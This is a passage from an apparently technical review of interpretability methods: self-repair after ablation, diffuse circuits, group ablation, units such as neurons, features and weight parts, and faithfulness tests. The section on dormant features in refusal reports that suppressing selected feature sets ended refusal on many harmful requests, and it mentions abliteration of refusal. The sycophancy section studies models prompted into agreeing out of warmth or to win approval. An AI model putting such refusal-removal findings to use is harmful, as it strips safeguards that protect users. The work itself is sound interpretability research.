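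A unit's weights partly predict how strongly it responds. The more closely its input weights align with what the core writes, the larger its γ tends to be, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 within each model. The alignment doesn't show whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the unit's contribution in the normal model about as well as it predicts γ.

The same responses appeared in the base versions of the four models, so chat training didn't create this compensation, at least for judging facts. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral base models, the counterweights restored 11% to 27% of the lost verdict, compared with 6% to 11% in the chat versions.

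Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in the three counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and in half of the cases it worked in the wrong direction. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because Rushing and Nanda removed outputs, which tends to shorten the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with another, which needn't shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't carry over to ordinary ablations.

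They then repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, using two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The copy-suppression head responded seven times as strongly as any other. Two heads hardly responded, and the tenth had a curved response, which became nearly straight once the researchers controlled the copy-suppression head along with the core.

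### What changes if the law is right

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that compensate for an ablation were already coupled to the core, and that the ablation only reveals the coupling. Earlier work treated them as reserves that take over when other components fail. The new account also offers a reason for the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. If each ablation disturbs the model by a different amount on each prompt, the amount of repair will vary even when every component follows a fixed rule. Others had come close to this view. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was roughly linear, and Rushing and Nanda warned that compensation might be a by-product of pushing the model into states it never normally reaches.

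The evidence doesn't establish that there is nothing more to self-repair. The experiments cover one kind of question with a one-word answer, plus ten heads in one small model. The researchers chose units with readable weights, so the mix of 52 counterweights and 16 relays may not be typical. Their control in GPT-2 used heads that the core can't reach, but about half of those never moved. Without the data from the normal run, one unreachable head started passing the test and two reachable ones stopped passing.

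Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out a component that is unconnected to the core in the normal model and becomes active only after an ablation. They leave refusal to future work, along with whether the law explains self-repair outside the indirect-object task.

The label "counterweight" also covers two kinds of unit with a negative γ, only one of which is a real alternative route to the answer. This distinction matters when listing the sources of a behaviour. If a unit's own value is positive, it has another source of information and still supports the answer when the core's signal is gone. If the value is negative, as in the Mistral neuron, the unit only opposes the answer less when that signal is gone.

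### Dormant features in refusal

The most direct evidence of self-repair in refusal comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* by Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025). They studied small Llama and Gemma chat models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of learned features, with only a few active on any input. For each of 861 harmful requests, they looked for a set of features that the model needed in order to refuse. Suppressing these sets ended refusal on about 70% of requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. The sets drew on 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

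Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests for which the search had picked them. But when the researchers left them out of the suppressed sets, the suppression ended refusal on fewer requests, 372 instead of about 600 in Llama and 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma.

Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so these features can only have made a difference if they became active after the originally active ones were suppressed. Prakash and colleagues saw this happen, and in Llama 74% of these features became active on chat-format tokens. A researcher who lists only the features active on a harmful request would miss all of them.

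It is less clear whether these features form a reserve system for refusal. About 97% of the Llama features that became active on format tokens did so on the marker that begins every text. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker's vector is the same whatever the user asks. Features that become active there are responding to the suppression, not to the harmful request. They may still affect refusal, because information from that position can reach later tokens, but their activation looks at least partly like a side effect of changing the model so heavily. In Gemma, the activity was spread over more tokens, and the opening marker had the largest share, at 16%.

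Prakash and colleagues also strengthened the dormant features on harmless requests. Gemma then described meditation as harmful or illegal and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it. Llama produced only some garbled text containing the word "no". These results link the features to refusal in Gemma, but the evidence for Llama is weak.

Their control doesn't test the dormant features separately either. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features ended refusal on no requests in Llama and five in Gemma, which shows that the selected sets as a whole affect refusal more than random active features do. A control for the dormant features would need to compare them with other inactive features.

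These features may not be the switching components that Ahmad and colleagues couldn't rule out. A sparse autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless its input is strong enough, so a gradual change in the stream can look like a switch. Suppressing the active features a little at a time would help to distinguish a gradual change from a real switch.

Other work on refusal mentions self-repair without isolating it. Researchers suspected it in Gemma 2B, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) lists it as one limit on what ablating heads can achieve in reasoning models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) suggests that stronger self-repair could be one reason refusal survives the same edit better in some newer models.

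### How self-repair distorts the scores

Backup and erasure affect F and N in different ways. Suppose a head P adds 1 to a behaviour's score, and a later component restores 0.7 when researchers ablate P. The later component could be a backup, which contributes nothing normally and 0.7 without P. Or it could be an eraser, which subtracts 0.7 normally and nothing without P. If no other component matters and every reference value is zero, the scores are:

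| | With a backup | With an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the unmodified model | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score with P ablated | 0.7 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| F of a circuit containing only P | 100% | 333% |
| N of the same circuit | 30% | 100% |

The backup lowers N because it can replace most of what P did. The eraser doesn't lower N, since the behaviour disappears without P, but it inflates F because nothing counteracts P when the circuit runs alone. In both cases, a complete circuit has to include the later component.

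This complicates the comparison of F with N. An F well above N can result from redundancy, but erasers outside the circuit produce the same pattern. An F above 100% suggests erasers, although in a large circuit other missing components may keep F below 100% even when erasers are present.

In the example with 620 components, F and N are both 33% for the top 20. Suppose backups among the other 600 restore a third of what ablating the top 20 removes. N falls to 22%, and the complement score rises from 67% to 78%. F stays at 33%, because components outside the circuit can't react in that test.

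Self-repair most distorts rankings made by ablating components one at a time. McGrath and colleagues point out that these rankings measure each component's effect in a damaged model, which may differ from its effect in the intact one. If a component adds 0.15 to the log-odds and other components make up for 70% of its loss, ablating it lowers the log-odds by only 0.045. That is 0.5% of the gap, so a 1% cut-off would exclude it. It would also rank below a component that adds 0.05 and gets no repair.

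Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair. They argue that circuit analysis only has to identify the important components, and that a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that even a large error won't change which ones are chosen. They add that borderline components could be misclassified. This is a bigger problem for a diffuse behaviour, where most components are borderline.

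### Testing the remedies

Researchers have three main ways to deal with self-repair: preventing later components from reacting, ablating them together with the original component, and changing the signal by degrees. The same example shows what the first two can reveal:

| Test | Change in score with a backup | Change in score with an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate P and let the later component react | −0.3 | −0.3 |
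| Ablate P and freeze the later component | −1 | −1 |
| Ablate only the later component | 0 | +0.7 |
| Ablate both | −1 | −0.3 |

Freezing holds later components at their normal outputs, so it recovers P's direct effect of 1. It can't show whether the later component is a backup or an eraser. It also blocks P's normal effects through other components, which makes it a poor test for early parts of a model.

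Freezing only the final normalisation is a milder option that removes the rescaling effect but lets heads and MLP layers react as usual. Rushing and Nanda suggest this, along with avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length of the stream most. They also suggest path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections. This is more precise, but it may not show what happens after a full ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, the backup heads contributed more after a full ablation of the retrieval heads. When the researchers removed only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup response was close to zero or slightly negative, so the loss of that input alone does not explain the backup response in that model.

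Joint ablation separates the two cases. Removing both components causes a drop of 1 if the later one is a backup and 0.3 if it is an eraser. It is hard to know which components to ablate together, because a backup looks irrelevant when tested alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that tests of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from components that do nothing. Its method first removes a primary set of components, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effect has grown. In GPT-2 small, this recovered the known backup heads and closed much of the circuit's incompleteness gap. The researchers also tested the method on eight other models from six architecture families.

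The method needs a primary set of components to start from. This set is easy to identify when a few name movers produce most of the behaviour, but harder when hundreds of weak components share it and any of them might compensate for any other. Removing more components can also trigger a larger reaction. Ahmad and colleagues tracked 12 Gemma units that normally oppose the verdict. Pushing both core neurons to a dose of −3, well past reversal, made ten of the units support the right answer, while pushing either neuron alone did so for only three.

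Ablating P by degrees can show whether a later unit responds in proportion to P or switches on only when P is almost gone. With P at half strength, an eraser or a backup that responds in proportion lets the score fall by 0.15, half of the fall under full ablation. A backup that stays off until P is almost gone lets the score fall by 0.5 at half strength but by only 0.3 under full ablation. Researchers still need a joint ablation, or the unit's own value, to tell a backup from an eraser.

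For refusal, a harmful request and a matching harmless one could supply the two ends of the scale. The weakest components would be the hardest to test. Suppose a neuron outputs 4.1 on the harmful request and 3.9 on the harmless one. Zero ablation gives it a dose of −40, far outside the range of −1 to +1 in which Ahmad and colleagues' law holds. Most of the resulting change is unrelated to the difference between the two requests, and later components may react to that part of the change instead of to the missing refusal signal. Setting the neuron to the value halfway between its two outputs avoids this, but that value has to be calculated separately for each of the hundreds of components and for every pair of requests.

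## Components that are weak alone and strong together

When hundreds of components each contribute a little, researchers can ablate many of them together and measure the combined effect. Suppose that ablating one head lowers a score by 0.02 on average, with a standard error of 0.02. That effect is too small to distinguish from noise. If the effects of 24 such heads simply add up, ablating all of them lowers the score by 0.48. If those effects also vary independently from prompt to prompt, the standard error grows only to about 0.10, so the combined effect is easy to distinguish from noise.

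*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, by Andrew Gao and William Gao of Stanford University, uses this approach. It explains few-shot classification rather than a safety behaviour such as refusal, so none of its numbers carry over directly. The prompt lists short sentences followed by made-up labels, such as "foo" after sentences about food and "bar" after sentences about animals, and the model must label a new sentence. The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). At a margin of 1 nat, the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

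Gao and Gao studied three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and no chat training. In their account, middle-layer heads attach to each label a record of the kind of sentence that came before it. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B look up the labels that match the new sentence. About two dozen "brake" heads offset the readers' bias towards recent examples by pushing against whichever label came last.

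### Ranking heads singly, then ablating them together

Gao and Gao ablated each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 of Llama-3.2-3B, one at a time. No single ablation moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of them moved it by 0.03 or less. Someone who saw only these results would probably conclude that these layers hardly matter.

The researchers then took the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes and ablated them together on newly drawn prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 nats for 24 random heads. Ablating the 20 heads that ranked highest as readers lowered the margin by 0.56 nats, while ablating 20 random heads made no difference.

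The new prompts are essential to this result because, if the ranking had been pure noise, its top 24 heads would have behaved like the random ones on them. The estimates are imprecise, though, with 95% intervals of 1.12 to 2.67 for the brakes and 0.12 to 1.01 for the readers. On prompts with six examples instead of twelve, the brakes still had a measurable effect but the readers didn't.

In Qwen3-4B, ablating a single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating 20 readers lowered it by 0.74, and ablating 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, nearly tripling it.

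### The exact sum and the cumulative curve

The residual stream is a sum, so the margin splits exactly into contributions from individual components. In Qwen3-4B, the contributions Gao and Gao recorded added up to the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats. On prompts with twelve examples, the margin was 0.68. Heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and late MLP layers subtracted 0.11.

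This agreement confirms that the researchers recorded the outputs correctly. It doesn't test faithfulness, since the sum would be right even in a network with random weights. The sum also attributes each part of the answer to the last component that wrote it. Switching the new sentence to one of the other class changed the margin by 1.33 nats, of which the readers' layers wrote only 0.36 directly. But in a separate patching experiment, the outputs of twenty readers carried 60% of the difference between two matched prompts. About two thirds of that reached the answer through later heads and MLP layers.

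The sum does show how widely the final step is spread across heads. Researchers can rank the heads by their contribution to the swing and keep a running total, starting with the largest. In Qwen3-4B, the top 14 of 1,152 heads account for half of the swing and the top 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, the top 8 account for half and the top 45 for 80%.

Published curves are hard to compare because they use different totals. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studied a model that tends to choose an option by its name even when the description points to another, and ablated each of the model's 448 heads. The top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed positive effect, and the top twenty for 44%. That total excludes the heads that oppose the behaviour. If supporting heads add 10 and opposing heads subtract 4, a group that adds 3 accounts for 30% of the positive total but 50% of the net total.

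Sorting components by noisy measurements also makes a curve look steeper than it is. In the earlier example, 600 weak components each add exactly 0.01. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 20 components that appear strongest will seem to supply about 11% of the group's total, although they really supply 3.3%. Researchers can avoid this by ranking components on one set of prompts and drawing the curve from measurements on another.

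### Why so many heads

No head in Qwen3-4B writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The swing needs at least four, because a head can switch from supporting one label to supporting the other. Gao and Gao conclude that the model uses many heads because each head's output is too weak, not because a single head can't tell the classes apart.

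The researchers' tests support only part of this. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, as expected if output strength is the bottleneck. But amplifying these three did not make up for ablating the other seventeen. With one pair of labels, ablating the seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Amplifying the three to four times their strength still left it 0.46 nats below normal, and the shortfall was larger at eight times. The other readers must carry some information that these three lack. The researchers say it is still an open question why training spread the computation this way.

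### Keeping only the named heads

The faithfulness test replaces every unnamed head's output at the position where the model answers. Gao and Gao started with 67 named heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text. The margin fell from 0.55 to −0.88 with the labels "foo" and "bar", and from 1.13 to −0.79 with "zorp" and "quil".

Random sets of the same size did about as well, at −0.79 and −0.83, and so did keeping no heads, at −0.81 and −0.82. The test didn't separate any set from any other, so its result is not evidence against the 67 heads. The replacement values were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts would have been. With about a thousand heads replaced at once, the later layers were probably receiving input unlike anything they normally process.

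The test became informative once the reference values came from matching prompts. By then, the circuit had grown to 79 heads, because Gao and Gao had ablated the remaining heads one at a time and added twelve of them. They later added another 110 that matter when the labels are real words such as "animal" and "food". With outputs taken from another matching prompt, the margins were:

| Heads that kept working | "foo" and "bar" | "zorp" and "quil" |
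|---|---|---|
| All (the normal model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

If the last row is the floor, the 79 heads have an F of 59% with one pair of labels and 51% with the other, and the random set has an F near zero. The 189 heads have an F of about 230% with either pair.

Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there no longer lowers the margin. The circuit doesn't contain everything the model uses, though. Removing those other heads raised the margin by 0.35 to 0.99 nats, depending on the layers and labels, so many of them must be additional brakes. The 189 heads are enough to produce the right label, but they don't reproduce the size of the model's margin.

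Even a matching reference can skew the test. In an early version, each prompt's replacement values came from the next prompt in the file, which turned out to contain the same sentences with the other pair of labels, so the replacements carried useful information about the answer. With the labels "foo" and "bar", the 79-head circuit seemed to beat the full model by 0.49 nats. After the correction, it scored 0.28 nats below the full model.

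### Six hundred tiny effects

Much of what the 79-head circuit lacked came from the first twenty layers. Ablating all the unnamed heads there worsened the result by 0.16 nats with one pair of labels and 0.29 with the other. Gao and Gao then ablated all 640 heads in these layers one at a time. Ablating the strongest head worsened the result by 0.037 nats, and ablating each of the next three worsened it by between 0.02 and 0.03. Each of the remaining 636 changed it by at most 0.02 in either direction. Adding the top four to the circuit hardly changed the effect of ablating the others together.

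The researchers describe this share as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each. A loss of 0.29 nats across 636 heads averages less than 0.0005 per head, so many of the effects must offset each other, unless the heads interact. If 144 prompts gave a standard error of 0.005 per head, detecting an individual head's effect of 0.0005 would take about 400 times as many prompts.

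Gao and Gao treat these layers as the circuit's input because they encode the new sentence before the lookup begins. That boundary is reasonable, but it excludes the most diffuse part of the computation from the list by definition. For refusal, a similar boundary could exclude everything the model does to recognise that a request is harmful.

### What replaces minimality

Minimality requires every component to be needed, but hardly any component here is needed on its own. Removing the most important single head in Qwen3-4B makes a difference of only 0.14 nats. Wang and colleagues used a more lenient test, in which a head passes if removing it matters once some other set of components, K, has also been removed. For most of their heads, K was the rest of the head's own class. Gao and Gao haven't run this test.

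The lenient version helps when heads duplicate each other, since ablating one half of an OR gate exposes the effect of the other half. It doesn't help when contributions add, because a head that contributes 0.01 does so regardless of what K contains. A lower threshold would let that head pass, but it would also let in heads that only seem to matter because of noise.

Researchers can still test whether the group as a whole has a larger effect than random groups from the same layers, on prompts they didn't use to choose it. They can also test whether the group is larger than it needs to be. *Deneb-Vritra* ablated increasing numbers of top-ranked heads on types of question not used in the ranking, and compared the effects with those of ablating random heads and the lowest-ranked heads. If the heads ranked 41st to 60th add no more than random heads, there is little reason to include them.

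Gao and Gao also test the direction that a group reads or writes. About twenty heads record what kind of sentence each label followed. No head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads. But the heads write along a single direction for each task. Adding this direction raised accuracy from 50% to 71% on sorting rules that the model normally can't learn from examples, while adding random directions made little difference.

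In another case, they measured how much of two heads' output about the new sentence fell within the set of directions that the readers respond to. The share was 64% (measured by squared length), compared with the roughly 4% expected if the heads wrote in unrelated directions.

A direction test can show that a direction matters and that a group of components writes to it, but it can't show that no other components write to it. One direction in Qwen3-4B signals whether any label has appeared twice, with a value of about +18 when one has and −21 when none has. Ablating the sixteen heads that detect repeats lowered the value from +18.3 to −0.3, roughly half of the way to −21. The researchers don't know what accounts for the other half of the difference.

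### Bias from choosing the group

The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments in general, describes a simple remedy: use one half of the data to select the winner and the other half to estimate its value. This removes the bias but widens the confidence interval, and the selection may be less accurate. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision.

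*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applies this more strictly to heads. It screens them on one set of prompts, ranks the survivors on another, calculates the replacement values on a third and measures the final effect on a fourth. Separate prompts for the replacement values seem especially worthwhile given the mistake with the neighbouring prompts in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*.

The number of heads in a screen matters too. Gao and Gao looked for heads missing from the circuit by testing 223 others in layers 20 to 27. Even if none of them had any effect, five or six would be expected to have a 95% interval entirely below zero. At least fifteen did, and ablating any one of eight of those lowered the margin by an estimated 0.03 nats or more. The researchers then ablated four of the eight together on new prompts. This lowered the margin by 0.12 to 0.25 nats, while ablating random groups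 of four raised it by 0.03, so at least some of the eight had a real effect.

New prompts from the same source correct for noise, but they don't show that the group of components stays the same when the task changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's effect varies a lot from one input to the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, and argues that this may make a comprehensive circuit for a task hard to find.

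In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, when real words replaced the made-up labels, the original sets of heads kept only 24% to 47% of the part of the margin that depends on the examples. Many of the additional heads the researchers found had attended to the same places with made-up labels, but had barely mattered there.

### Groups that interact

The effect of ablating two groups, A and B, is

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + interaction(A, B)

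Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version for any number of components, with an interaction term for every pair and every larger subset. With 600 components, there are 179,700 terms for the pairs before counting larger subsets. Group ablation measures the total effect without separating these terms, so it works even when they can't be calculated, but it doesn't show how the effect is divided among the components.

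The interactions can be large. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B, ablating the unnamed heads together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats with one pair of labels, although their individual effects added up to only 0.01. Ablating some of these heads alone raised the margin, but Gao and Gao found that it no longer did so once the others had been ablated. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that ablating the three name movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

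Effects can also overlap. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied several forms of sycophancy, a safety-relevant behaviour. Ablating its six priority heads together had only 17% to 24% of the effect expected from adding up their individual results. For one form of sycophancy, the figure for the top ten heads was 96%. Yet all ten together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the full layers' effect, so a group of heads can have a larger effect than any of its members and still account for very little of the behaviour.

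Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues give an example from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Whether the rest of the model helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the circuit is working. The researchers could interpret many of the interactions in this circuit because its heads have distinct jobs. They warn that when a function is diffuse, interactions mix many relationships and are hard to interpret.

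Ablating a very large group can also damage the model so much that it is hard to attribute the result to any particular mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads into communities and tested how GPT-2 large continues repeated text. Ablating the five heads that most strongly follow repetition had an effect of 3.6%, while ablating their whole community, 184 of the model's 720 heads, had an effect of 108.5%. But matched random sets had effects of 20% to 24%, and removing the community raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 120.

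### Opposing groups

Group ablation can also miss an important population if its members work against each other. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied small Pythia models that had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers from four examples. Some heads, called writers, supported the right answer, and others, called cancellers, suppressed it. In the smallest model, on one kind of rule, zeroing eight writers lowered the score by 0.25 nats and zeroing six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all fourteen left the score unchanged, so testing them only as a group would have made them look unimportant.

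The near-perfect balance is partly due to replacing outputs with zeros. With average outputs instead, the joint ablation lowered the score by 0.17. The models' accuracy on these tasks was also only 55% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. Still, replacing the cancellers' outputs with zeros raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule.

Researchers therefore need to rank heads by the sign of their effect as well as its size. Across the three models, Wang took the 20 heads with the largest effects in either direction. For one kind of rule, these included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the other, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Roles can also change with the task. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when the model had to produce antonyms.

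As with the indirect-object circuit, leaving out parts that work against the behaviour can make a circuit outperform the whole model. In *Circuit Condensation*, circuits for a grammatical agreement task had a median accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 76.4% for the original models. Researchers may be tempted to leave such parts out because including them can lower a circuit's faithfulness score. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, adding six missed heads to a circuit raised its faithfulness from 78% to 89%. Adding a seventh, which worked against the behaviour, lowered it to 82%, although the model uses that head as well.

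## Whether the spread depends on the unit of description

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads, whole layers or the connections between them, because a transformer's design divides it that way. But training doesn't force a model to keep each function within a single head. A behaviour that depends on hundreds of heads may involve hundreds of separate contributions, or a few operations that each run across many heads. Describing the model in other units can help distinguish these cases.

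| Unit | What one unit is | How many there are |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | One of the parallel parts of an attention layer | 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| MLP neuron | One number inside an MLP layer, with a fixed vector that it writes to the stream | 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | A direction that a separately trained network uses to rebuild the model's activations | 32,768 per autoencoder in one set for Llama 3.1 8B |
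| Weight part | A learned piece of a weight matrix that reads one direction and writes another | About 10,000 in use in one four-layer model |
| Direction | Any direction in the space of activations | No limit |

### One direction, 400 heads

Suppose 400 heads write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, and each head's output is a vector of length 1. On a harmful request, each head writes 0.02 along the refusal direction. The rest of its output is unrelated to what the other heads write.

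A vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a projection of about 0.016 (1/√4,096) onto a random direction, so a single head's contribution of 0.02 to the refusal direction doesn't stand out. Over 400 heads, though, these contributions add up to 8, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel and leave about 0.3 along a typical direction. Erasing the refusal direction removes all 8, but ablating 20 of the heads removes only 0.4, or 5%. Researchers can therefore describe the same signal as one direction or as 400 heads.

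However, the difference between two averages is always a single vector, so finding one refusal direction is little evidence that the computation is simple. Specifying a direction here also takes 4,096 numbers, while specifying a neuron takes only its index, so ten directions are a longer explanation than ten neurons. A small circuit is more impressive if the researchers chose the units before they looked at the behaviour.

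### Two ways to divide an MLP layer

Arora and colleagues compared units on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence. The simplest is "The parents", which needs "are" and not "is". In a harder kind, such as "The secretaries near the cars", another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each kind, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested circuits of increasing size on 40 other pairs.

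The most telling comparison is between two ways of dividing the same MLP layers. An MLP layer first computes thousands of neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the stream. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of that output vector as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The model and the task were the same, so using the output coordinates had made the computation look far more spread out than necessary. The researchers think this is because each activation passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes individual neurons more likely to have distinct roles. Each output coordinate mixes all the neurons in the layer.

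Sparse-autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers ranked both with integrated gradients. They closed this gap by switching to RelP, an attribution method that needs one backward pass instead of ten, and this led to the circuit of about 200 neurons. Some of the remaining spread had therefore come from the ranking, because a circuit has to be larger to reproduce the behaviour when unimportant neurons are ranked ahead of important ones. Neuron activations had a similar advantage over output coordinates in two Gemma 2 models.

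The figure of 200 counts a neuron at two token positions as two units. It covers only the MLP layers and leaves out the attention heads, which carry information about the subject to the position where the model picks the verb. Choosing between two forms of a verb is a much narrower task than deciding whether to refuse.

On a less constrained task, the circuit became harder to read. When Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening any of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Leaving them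 out makes the diagram easier to understand, but the model may well need those neurons, so a complete list would have to include them.

### Parts that cross heads

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far its input points along v and writes that amount along u. The training procedure is meant to find parts such that only a few matter for any given token, and the others can be switched off, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much. The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position.

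An attention layer stores the weights of all its heads in the same matrices, so a part can stretch across several heads, and most do. In the model's second attention layer, one of the six heads attends mainly to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it the previous-token head, although other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of parts, which together help determine where all six heads attend. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. So this behaviour is spread across several heads but can be traced to just two weight parts.

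Other computations still involve many parts when described in these units. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. The researchers found six parts that raise this to 90% when all the others are switched off. They then let an optimiser switch the other parts partly or fully back on to lower the probability as far as it could, and it fell below 0.05%. When they searched for a circuit that could withstand this, they found one with 150 parts, but the optimiser could still lower the probability to 44%, so they concluded that this circuit was also incomplete. For predicting a closing bracket, the first kind of search gave 14 parts and the second gave 158.

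Wang and colleagues' subset test removes pieces of the circuit, while this test by Bushnaq and colleagues restores pieces of the complement, the rest of the model. An ordinary faithfulness test checks only the case where the complement is entirely off. In that case, the six parts do better than the whole model because nothing is supporting other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the circuit literature has underestimated circuit sizes for this reason.

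The test could also overestimate how many parts a circuit needs, because an optimiser that can combine thousands of supposedly irrelevant parts may find disturbances that would never occur in practice. The researchers acknowledge this and haven't settled how much robustness to demand. They used only four optimisation steps to test the 150-part circuit. The decomposition as a whole holds up moderately well against 20 steps but fails badly at 160, so the size of a "complete" circuit depends partly on how many steps the optimiser runs.

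### Sycophancy in directions and in heads

*Gotta Catch them all* compared directions with heads for a behaviour closer to refusal. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to play someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They also ran each situation with a neutral persona. For each mode of sycophancy, they subtracted the neutral activations from the sycophantic ones and extracted the directions that captured most of the variation in the difference.

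| Mode | Effect recovered by adding 8 directions | Effect of removing 32 directions | Effect of ablating the top ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 86% | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Approval-seeking | 98% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Conflict avoidance | 40% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The first column compares a neutral run, with the directions added, against a full run of that mode. The other two give disruption as a share of the disruption from zeroing full layers.

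Approval-seeking has the most compact representation, since eight directions recover nearly all of its effect. But none of the 96 heads the study tested mattered much more for approval-seeking than for the other modes, whereas 26 mattered much more for warmth than for the others. This is much like the example of the 400 heads, where no specialised head produced the single direction.

Only the approval-seeking figure in the first column is reliable. Its standard deviation across situations was 34 percentage points, compared with about 230 for each of the other modes. For conflict avoidance, the average fell from 153% with four directions to 40% with eight and 12% with sixteen.

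Adding the directions has a large effect and removing them has a small one, which suggests redundancy. But a simpler explanation may be that the researchers removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could still read the persona from the instructions earlier in the prompt.

The low percentages for the heads are based on how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Zeroing a whole layer disrupts far more than sycophancy, so a result of 4.4% doesn't mean that the ten heads produce 4.4% of the sycophancy. Measuring their contribution to sycophancy would require ablating the heads and then scoring the model's answers for it.

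### Making the circuit smaller by retraining

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made circuits smaller by changing the model. They added a gate to every link through which one token can attend to another, then continued training with a penalty on open gates. A constraint kept the model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, close to the original level. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

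On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the logit difference, while the retrained model needed 9. On the other tasks, including indirect-object and greater-than, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

This shows that a model can copy letters with far fewer than 61 heads and still predict text about as well. Much of the spread in the original model is therefore unnecessary for the task. But the nine heads may not have been the core of the original circuit, because retraining changes the weights. The researchers also trained the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, but two models can make the same predictions in different ways. Ablating the same nine heads in the original GPT-2 would be a useful check. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as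 complete explanations.

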